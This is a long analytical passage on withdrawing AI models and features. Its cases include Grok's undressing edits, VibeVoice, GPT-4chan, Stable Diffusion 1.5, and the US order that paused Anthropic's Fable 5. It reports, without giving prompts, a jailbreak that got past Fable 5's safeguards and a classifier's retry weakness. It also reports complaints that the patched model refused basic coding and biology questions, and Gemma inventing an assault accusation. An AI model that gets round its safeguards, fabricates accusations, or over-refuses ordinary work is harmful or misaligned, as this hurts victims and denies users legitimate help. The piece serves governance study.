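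xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. This fits the evidence poorly. AI Forensics found that users had needed no tricks, only simple requests, and X's first restriction came eight days after the surge began.

The European investigation still had no outcome on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the old ones. Large platforms already had to assess the risks of their services, but X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

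### Harm that a correction can't undo

Gemini's false pictures offended people, and could have misled a child who saw one without an explanation. But a correction repairs most of this damage, because Google could apologise and explain the mistake, and anyone who had seen a picture of a Black Nazi soldier could look up who served in the German army.

Nobody can correct an intimate image in this way, because people who have seen it can't unsee it, and knowing that it is fake doesn't restore the victim's privacy. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which showed that the harm could include isolation and a breakdown in victims' social lives.

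Deleting the images is also slow. On 2 January most of the content Bouchaud had collected was still online, although Grok's account had acknowledged the abuse. Fortune (2026) reports that many victims told reporters X had not answered their complaints. In an earlier audit that Fontana and colleagues describe, X removed none of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity in three weeks, but it quickly removed images they reported as copyright violations.

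Even a successful deletion can leave traces. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites that host sexualised deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that were already offline, for example because the authorities had seized them. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but a victim may not find an image until long after others have copied it.

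A group therefore has to act before it has finished investigating. Suppose *p* is the probability that a reported fault is real, *H* is the lasting harm it would do during the investigation, and *C* is the loss from switching off the function for that time. A pause is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. For pictures of Vikings, *H* is small because a correction undoes most of the harm, so the group can reasonably wait for good evidence. For sexualised edits of real people, *H* is so large that even a modest *p* justifies a pause.

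Conger and colleagues' estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Five days passed between the account's promise of a fix and the paywall, so if X had switched off image editing on 3 January, it could have prevented roughly a million of these images. Users would have temporarily lost an image editor, but could still have asked Grok to answer questions and check facts.

The burden of proof should also depend on whether a correction can undo the harm. If it can, the group can fairly ask critics to show a pattern before it removes a useful function. If it can't, a few examples that the group can reproduce should be enough to switch the function off, and the group should have to show that its repair works before switching the function back on. Google and X did nearly the opposite. Google kept a function off for six months over pictures it could have corrected, and X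 tried out its repairs while the function was still producing undressed images of people.

Some people who wanted such images would have found another tool, but Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted more than four times as many sexualised images of women in an average day, though videos and pictures aren't directly comparable.

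A more serious objection is that almost any model can do some permanent harm, so a rule like this could require groups to take down almost every model. A chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice may injure them for life. The rule is easier to defend when the group can reproduce the fault and switch off only the function that causes it. X could have disabled edits to uploaded photographs of people and still let users generate other images, such as a picture of a rocket.

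## When the weights are public: what removal can achieve

A group that has published a model's weights can't shut the model down, because downloaded copies keep working after the group deletes the model's page. X, by contrast, could have switched off Grok's image editor at any time.

Removal therefore mostly affects people who don't have the model yet. Suppose 3,000 people have downloaded Heron, the invented chatbot, and 50 more do so every day. If the lab deletes the download page and 10 of those 50 find a mirror, the deletion prevents 40 downloads a day but leaves the 3,000 existing copies in use. This helps if Heron's fault is that it misleads students, because fewer of them will use it. But if the problem is one fraudster using it to write scam messages, removal achieves almost nothing, because the fraudster needs only one copy.

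### Why nobody can call the weights back

Many copies are on private computers. People were using an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion to make abuse images, and Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of that version, "We can't take that back" (Fortune, 2023).

Other copies are public. In 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. Users then archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). 404 Media found that they gave the copies bland names such as "Test model" and built a website where people could look up a deleted model and find its new address. Hugging Face's rules prohibited such models, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) concludes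 that a platform can't fully recall what it has let people share, however strict its later rules are.

People also build new models from existing ones, for example by fine-tuning a model (training it further on their own examples) or compressing it to run on a laptop. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that models fine-tuned from another model account for 21 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, and models at least two steps removed from an original account for 7 percent. Most of these derived models are complete files with their own pages, so they keep working after the original is taken down. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that, on average, other users had repackaged each language model stripped of its safeguards 2.4 times, so deleting the original removes only one of several sources.

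Licences rarely help a developer withdraw a model once its weights are public. Microsoft released its speech model VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change, share or sell it as long as they include the licence text. Microsoft can choose stricter terms for its next model, but it would have trouble taking back permission it has already given.

### What removal still changes

Many programs download a model automatically from a fixed address, and they stop working when the model's maker deletes its page. A programmer who knows of a mirror can fix this in a minute by changing the address, but a beginner following an old tutorial may give up or choose another model.

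After removal, the maker usually stops fixing bugs and adapting the model to new software, so it gets harder to run each year unless volunteers take over. Removal also withdraws the maker's endorsement, which gives employers, conferences and hosting platforms a reason to refuse the model.

### VibeVoice

VibeVoice turns a written script into speech, and can produce a 90-minute podcast with four speakers. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025, according to the project's GitHub page (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). Eleven days later, the company announced on that page that it had found people using the model in ways that didn't match its stated purpose.

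Microsoft did not describe the misuse. The model's documentation, which a user copied into *VibeVoice 1.5B*, prohibits cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, for example to demand a ransom or get past a voice check. Impersonation is therefore the obvious guess, but outsiders can't confirm it or tell how many cases Microsoft had found.

Microsoft has published two versions of the notice, both dated 5 September. The GitHub user ivanrdg preserved the first in *VibeVoice*. In it, Microsoft said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". This describes a pause, but Microsoft could never meet the condition for ending it, because people could go on misusing existing copies whatever the company did to its own version. *vibevoice-models*, a mirror of the whole VibeVoice family, links to a copy of the largest model that another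 user had uploaded on 4 September.

In the later version, Microsoft wrote only that "we have removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository". This wording is more accurate because it describes what the company did without making a promise. But Microsoft kept the original date and did not mention the change, so a new reader wouldn't know that the company had once suggested the code might return. The copy with the first wording also includes news from 9 December, so the impossible condition probably stayed up for at least three months.

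Both versions could give the impression that Microsoft had withdrawn the whole model. In fact it removed some parts and left others.

| Part of the release | What Microsoft did | Where it stood in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code for long speech | Removed it in September 2025 | Available in copies |
| Weights of VibeVoice-Large | Removed them and marked them "Disabled" | Available in copies |
| Weights of VibeVoice-1.5B | Left them up | Available from Microsoft |
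| Weights of VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B | Released them in December 2025 | Available from Microsoft |
| Technical paper | Left it up | Available |

The Hugging Face page for Microsoft's smaller model, VibeVoice-1.5B, still offered the original weight files in August 2026. Anyone could combine them with a copy of the deleted code. Microsoft did not explain why it removed the large model and kept the small one. Perhaps the large one sounded more convincing, but both came with the same warning against cloning voices.

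Microsoft's *VibeVoice* list of models on Hugging Face showed 35,100 downloads for VibeVoice-1.5B in July 2026 and 649,000 for the Realtime model, about 18 times as many. Hugging Face's counter normally covers the last month and counts one person's repeated downloads separately. The difference may partly reflect the missing code, since most people prefer a model that its maker supports. But the Realtime model is smaller and starts speaking in about 300 milliseconds, so it might have been more popular anyway.

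Microsoft designed the Realtime model to be harder to misuse. Speech models of this type copy a voice from a voice prompt, normally a short recording of someone talking. Microsoft instead supplied a set of voices that it had already converted into the model's internal format. It said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the speech start sooner. The release gave users no simple way to add another person's voice, and Microsoft asked anyone who wanted a different voice to contact the team.

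Leaving out the converter is a better safeguard than the notice because it doesn't depend on users obeying a rule. A skilled user might still build one, but as long as Microsoft offers VibeVoice-1.5B, a person who wants to clone a voice has little reason to do so.

The mirror's description lists further safeguards, including a spoken disclaimer, a hidden watermark, and logs of users' requests to detect abuse. It claims that all of them are built into the weights. The logs can't be, because the weights are only a file of numbers and can't send users' requests from a laptop to Microsoft. A group should check which of its safeguards will still work on other people's computers before relying on them.

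Volunteers have since undone some of the inconvenience caused by the withdrawal. Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf* is a version of the large model for Transformers, a standard software library for running such models. In August 2026, many programmers could use this version more easily than the original files alone.

### WizardLM 2

People can copy public weights within hours of their release. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model that they described as one of the most powerful open models to date, and deleted it a few hours later. According to a report by The Information, quoted in 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, they had "accidentally missed" a required test of whether the model produced toxic text. Several people had downloaded the model before the researchers deleted it, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging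 Face.

The stated reason is believable, since a company would hardly invent such an embarrassing mistake. Unlike in the other cases, nobody had shown that anything was wrong with WizardLM 2. The researchers had broken a rule by releasing the model before testing it, and deleting it put them back in compliance. The deletion made little difference to the public, who could still get the untested model from copies other people had posted.

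People who already had copies of the model needed the result of the missing test. A group that has removed a model should still run any missing test and publish the result, even if it never releases the model again. The result can reassure people using copies if the model passes, or show them what to filter if it fails. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

The easiest remedy would have been a release script that blocks publication of the weights until someone has attached the test results. If a group forgets to test a hosted demo, it can close the demo, run the test and reopen, but it must test weights before release because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

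### GPT-4chan and the host's right to decide

People other than a model's maker sometimes remove it. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, released a model called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from a forum notorious for far-right hatred, then let it post there more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

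Gorwa and Veale (2023) recount in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that Hugging Face had no content policy covering the model. Its staff argued the case publicly on the model's page, in a thread called *Decision to Post* that KCramer had opened. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first kept the model up on two conditions: Kilcher had to warn people about it clearly, and Hugging Face would switch off the box that let visitors try it on the page.

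Delangue thought researchers could learn from the model. It had done slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and he took this as a sign that the test had limitations.

A doctor and safety researcher had already argued in the thread that the model was too risky to leave open to everyone, since the bot had sent thousands of hateful messages to a forum popular with teenagers. The doctor suggested treating the model like medical data, which researchers often get only after they register, describe their project and sign an agreement. In reply, a defender of the model asked for a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-J, or a list of swear words, did not. After Delangue explained his decision, another user pointed out that the two conditions missed the main danger, which is that someone with the weights can automate thousands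 of nasty messages instead of getting them one at a time by typing into a box.

That objection was right, and Hugging Face seems to have accepted it. It rushed out a feature that made people agree to terms before downloading, and later blocked the model completely. But users had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. When one user couldn't get past the new terms requirement, another replied in the same thread with links to copies on GitHub and the Internet Archive.

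A host has the right to decide what it stores and promotes, and Hugging Face didn't need Kilcher's permission. It had less justification for making up the rules during the dispute, because Kilcher could not have known them when he uploaded the model. Its decision also did not bind other sites, but Hugging Face could stop lending the model its name and convenient tools while researchers were debating whether such work was acceptable at all. The Gradient (2022) notes that hundreds of researchers and developers signed a statement condemning how Kilcher had used the model.

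Hugging Face also left an explanation on the model's old page. *The Strange Saga of GPT-4chan* records a banner stating that "access to this model has been disabled", followed by a warning against using it to generate harmful content. Someone who later found a copy could therefore learn that the host had removed the original on purpose.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a disputed reason

The New York company Runway created version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion with funding from Stability AI, as IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) explains. The two companies disagreed about who could publish it. Users in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's original page, describe a takedown request from Stability AI that was soon reversed. Some thought Stability AI had no right to make the request, while another called Runway's version a "pirated copy".

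The more serious problem was that the model had been trained on LAION, a huge index of online images. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, one version of the index. LAION took its dataset down at once, but Runway left the model on Hugging Face for another eight months.

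On 29 August 2024, Runway deleted the model. The next day it called the deletion a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

The timing suggests a withdrawal rather than a planned retirement. Only days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available. The deletion also came one day before LAION released a cleaned dataset with more than 2,000 suspect links removed, which was bound to bring the subject back into the news. Neither proves that Runway acted because of the abuse images, and a model from 2022 may well have been due for retirement. But companies usually announce a planned retirement in advance and suggest a replacement. Instead, a user had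 to warn others that the address no longer worked, in a post on another model's page titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*.

The stated reason mattered to people with copies. Keeping a model that is merely old is harmless and even useful for comparing results, but a responsible user would want to stop using one whose maker believes it learned from images of real children being abused. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn from distribution because they had learned from such images and could still produce them. Runway gave hosts nothing they could cite to justify removing their copies.

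Copies of Stable Diffusion v1-5 soon replaced Runway's original. In *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, ZXC172 points to a copy with the same hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file) as Runway's, so the two files are almost certainly identical. ZXC172 says the archive is for technical purposes, such as testing old models. In *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, flishh offers another copy and calls the original "now deprecated", repeating Runway's explanation.

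These copies are on Hugging Face, which had blocked GPT-4chan even though its maker wanted to share it. A maker who has allowed redistribution usually can't order a host to delete other people's copies, so hosting copies of a model that its maker deleted is less inconsistent than it looks. The host has to apply its own rules, which is much easier when the maker has given an honest reason for the deletion.

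### Whether withdrawn datasets and models fall out of use

The best measurements of what removal achieves concern datasets. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined two datasets that their creators took down in 2019 after criticism over privacy. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus, and MS-Celeb-1M contained images of faces that Microsoft had collected.

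Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives. In the sampled papers from 2020, the year after the takedowns, researchers had used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. If the rest of the papers were similar, the totals would be about 365 and 270. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team had earlier found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal.

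Some of these researchers had probably finished their experiments before the takedown, since a paper can take a year to appear. The counts also don't measure how much use the takedowns prevented, because nobody knows how popular the datasets would otherwise have been. Still, they show that taking down a dataset is far from enough to end its use.

Derivatives seem to have mattered more than copies of the original. Peng and colleagues could still download the original MS-Celeb-1M from two archives but couldn't find the original DukeMTMC anywhere. Yet DukeMTMC appeared in more of the 2020 papers they read, mostly through smaller datasets that other researchers had extracted from it, so its creators' removal of the original did little to limit its use.

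The creators had also failed to tell people clearly to stop using the datasets. Microsoft replaced the MS-Celeb-1M website with filler text and told a reporter that it had removed the data "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised publicly, but not on the dataset's page, which stopped loading. The licences disappeared with the pages. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research and forbidden redistribution. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 18 of them under licences that permitted commercial use.

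A clear objection from someone with authority can work better. In 2020 the ethics panel of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, decided that a paper should not use the DukeMTMC dataset, and the conference accepted the paper only on condition that its authors remove every result based on it. The panel noted that the authors might not have known about the problem, because many others still used the data uncritically. Researchers have a strong reason to comply because they need conferences to publish their work, but a hobbyist running a model at home has no such reason.

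There is weak evidence that use eventually declines. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched for GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022 and found four, whereas Peng and colleagues had found 21. But the two searches used different methods, which could explain much of the drop. Better datasets may also have replaced MS-Celeb-1M, as usually happens after a few years.

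For models, the most relevant figures come from Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. They examined 23,947 image models that people had advertised for purposes banned by hosting sites, mostly sexual content, and found that 41 percent of the listings were copies one site had taken from another. CivArchive, a site that preserves access to models that other sites delete, listed 8,318 of the models, and 997 of those had already disappeared from Civitai, where they came from.

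Wang and colleagues started from an archive of surviving models, so their count leaves out any model that Civitai had deleted and nobody had saved. The 12 percent is therefore not the share of removals that fail. To measure how often removal works, researchers would have to start with a list of deleted models and search for each one. The attempt to map public models found 1,612 deleted source models, which would be a good list to start from because it includes ordinary models as well as notorious ones.

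CivArchive mostly stores links, and many of the files are on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files there to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore remove many copies by checking a few hundred accounts, even though about 80 percent of the collections had no useful description. It could also compare hashes with those of files that other sites have banned, but this would catch only exact copies, because changing a single number in a file changes its hash.

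### What a group can do

The most effective step is to host a demo first and publish the weights only if the demo goes well. Microsoft noticed the misuse of VibeVoice within eleven days. If it had offered the model only on its own computers for the first month, it might have seen the same misuse while it could still switch the model off. A demo won't reveal all the misuse, since some people will wait for the weights so they can remove the safeguards. The group can also hold back one part permanently, as Microsoft did with the tool for adding new voices.

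Gating requires people to register or agree to terms before they can download a model. A form asking for a name, an email address and a purpose will put off some casual users, and it gives the group a list of people to contact if it later finds a serious fault. The gate has to be in place from the first day; GPT-4chan's was added later. A gate won't stop an approved user from posting the file elsewhere, so if a single leaked copy could do great harm, a group shouldn't publish the model even behind a gate.

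If the group withdraws the weights, it should write to the maintainers of derivatives. Many model pages on Hugging Face name the model they were built from, so the Heron lab could list the declared derivatives in about an hour. It should start with the most popular ones and with accounts that repackage many models. The message should explain whether the fault carries over. A compressed version will almost certainly still reproduce the home addresses, but heavy retraining might have removed some of them, and the maintainers will need a test to find out.

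Warning people early also prompts them to make copies. Wang and colleagues saw a mass migration of models to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The lab should therefore delete the files first and send its messages within the same hour.

Finally, the group should replace the download page with a notice. For Heron it could read: "We withdrew all versions of Heron on 14 July because they can reproduce private home addresses. Please stop using them and delete your copies. Fine-tuning may not remove the fault. The original licence and a test for the fault are below." A notice like this takes an hour's work, and it would have answered most of the questions that the removal of MS-Celeb-1M left open.

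The lab could publish the hashes of the withdrawn files so that people can recognise copies. This would be sensible for Heron, since most of its users don't want to leak anyone's address. If people want a model because it is harmful, the lab should send the hashes privately to hosting platforms, because people can also use a hash to find a deleted model through the Civitai archivists' website.

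## When a government, regulator or politician demands withdrawal

In the cases so far, a model's makers or the company hosting it decided whether to take it down. In June 2026 the US government forced that decision on Anthropic, which switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. They came back less than three weeks later. Google faced much weaker pressure in late 2025, when a senator complained about its Gemma model. It removed Gemma from one website but left it available elsewhere. A group that receives a demand like either of these needs to know whether it has to obey and what evidence it can ask for.

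### How the US government stopped Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations, which used Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a newer model to a small number of Glasswing partners as Mythos 5 and, with much stronger safeguards, to the public as Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

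Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested those safeguards and found a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstruct what followed in *The week that changed AI*, using interviews with people on several sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a White House call about another subject, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

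Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat it did not explain.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from accessing either model without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Customers could also reach them through other companies' cloud services, and Anthropic had to ask Amazon's cloud unit to cut off "all users in all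 regions", as AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports. Anthropic's other models kept running. This was a pause, since the company said it was working to restore access, but it couldn't give a date because that was up to the government.

A university lab could easily end up in the same position. If the invented Heron lab lets people use its chatbot without registering, it can't exclude foreign nationals either. The order would also lock out any foreign doctoral students who built the model and would be needed to repair it.

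Access returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that a second letter on 26 June allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use that model again but did not address exemptions for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day, after more than 18 days of being unavailable. It had been public for less than four days before the shutdown.

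### What the evidence supports

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about what the researchers reached on the other side.

According to Anthropic, the model identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. On the day of the shutdown, the company described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. When it later tested other models on the same examples, weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it asked to write the exploit code succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

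David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. He wrote that the jailbreak defeated the guardrails separating the consumer model from the cyber capabilities of Mythos, and that anything that makes a cyberweapon usable is serious. Officials told Axios that they didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos.

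Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence either side has published. It is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because the same jailbreak might also produce dangerous outputs. A tester could check this by using the jailbreak on harder tasks that the underlying model can do and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no capability beyond Opus 4.8's, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published results from such a test.

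Anthropic could also have reported whether anyone else had used the technique. It keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it presumably had complete records of the model's few days in public. Anthropic did not mention searching those records in its account of the model's return.

The government has published less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government considered inadequate.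 But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and safeguards can be very strong compared with other companies' and still be too weak for a model like this one.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work. Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic chose to show her the report, and a reader chosen by the government might have disagreed.

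| Disputed question | The administration's account | Anthropic's account | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the jailbreak unlock? | The cyber capabilities of Mythos | Results that weaker models can match | A published test on tasks that weaker models fail |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, it would neither fix the fault nor pull the model | No, it received no details and never refused a fix | Written records of Friday's calls |
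| Did the government accept the launch? | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | The government explicitly approved it | The approval, if it was in writing |
| Did suspected Chinese access matter? | Yes, according to a person familiar with the matter | The White House didn't raise it in talks about the jailbreak | The department's risk assessment |

Some of these disputes are about simple facts. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), an official said the company had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic claims the government explicitly approved the launch, according to Axios' *They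 screwed us* (2026), but a source close to the company had earlier said only that the government did not object.

The stated reason doesn't fit the order well. The letter's legal ground was the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. The rule it relied on concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order also covered a Canadian accountant. The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order included Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and was available only to vetted partners.

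Concern about who had access to Mythos explains this better. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The company named in other news reports denies any such link. According to the same Post report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have triggered a step that some officials already wanted to take. This is consistent with Kessler's denial that the order was based on a phone call.

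Many people suspected that the export controls were revenge. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the controls. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute, and the administration lifted the controls once Anthropic had repaired the fault. It would have had less reason to do so if it mainly wanted to punish the company. Still, the administration might have given a company it had better relations with more than 90 minutes.

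### The price of return

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to catch the technique in Amazon's report and says the classifier works in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the remaining cases, the company says, the response may include some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

A 99 percent block rate protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts are also easier to notice, so someone needs to monitor the classifier for them. The 99 percent figure covers only the reported technique, which the classifier's developers knew about when they trained it.

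Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it did not publish how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports that within days some users complained that coding was more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. The newsletter's publisher discloses a tie to Amazon's board.

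Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that are relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, listed similar terms, under which Anthropic would detect and address risks, help to develop standards, and report malicious activity.

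During the talks, officials had reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts told Herrera and Nolan's magazine that no known method can make any model's guardrails that secure. The government settled for fixing one fault and a closer working relationship. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, but he did not say what level of risk would have been too high. If the department had told Anthropic on 12 June that a classifier for this one technique would be enough, the company could have started on it that evening.

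The order also changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, even without a letter from the Commerce Department. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse. Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck said in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that security leaders had become wary of depending on hosted models that can suddenly become unavailable worldwide.

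### Gemma and a senator's complaint

Google's Gemma is a family of small models whose weights anyone can download. In autumn 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had generated a false sexual assault accusation against her. The links provided as support led to error pages and unrelated articles. Blackburn called this defamation and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

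At the start of November, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. Google said on X that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, which Google had never intended. Gemma stayed available through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights.

Google's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A small model invents facts easily, and a developer is more likely to know this than a member of the public who finds the model on a Google website. But the post didn't mention Blackburn, although her complaint was almost certainly the trigger. Google must also have known for months that people could ask factual questions in AI Studio, since the page had a text box for entering them.

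This was a restriction, since Google closed one route to the model and left the others open. It made casual users less likely to read a false accusation and believe it. It didn't fix the fault, because the same model would presumably give the same answer through the API. Google could have kept the page open and blocked questions about crimes by named people, which would also have protected people other than senators.

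Blackburn also complained that Google's models were biased against conservatives, which one false answer can't establish. Google could have tested this in an afternoon by asking Gemma the same question about all 100 senators, 20 times each, and comparing the results by party. If Gemma made false accusations against Democrats and Republicans equally often, that would be a serious problem, but it wouldn't be evidence of political bias. Publishing the results would have answered her complaint better than removing the page did.

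Senators can hold hearings and write laws, so a large company has good reasons to keep them happy, but Blackburn had no power to order the removal. Google was free to refuse, so it should have defended the removal as its own decision.

### Who can legally order a withdrawal

No US law gives an agency general power to take down AI models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export control law instead.

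The department sent an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the letter could apply to foreign nationals in Anthropic's own offices.

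Lawyers disagree about whether this authority extends to a chatbot. Mayer Brown notes that the department's bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau the power over remote access that the letter assumed it already had. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or source code. The department could reply that a foreign competitor can train its own model on a huge number of those answers, a technique called distillation. But the essay notes that compiled software is exempt from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

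Rozenshtein finds the department's position at least plausible, because some answers, such as help with cyberattacks, might count as controlled technology. But Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The Next Web (2026) reports that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. A group that receives such a letter should treat it as binding until a court rules otherwise, because it carries the threat of criminal and civil penalties.

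The European Union has written its powers into the AI Act. Articles 79 and 93 have both applied since 2 August 2026.

| Legal power | Who can use it | On what grounds | What the maker gets first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority | An AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Exact reasons, and normally at least 10 working days to respond |
| AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | A general-purpose model, where a measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The same rights, and possibly a structured dialogue about remedies |
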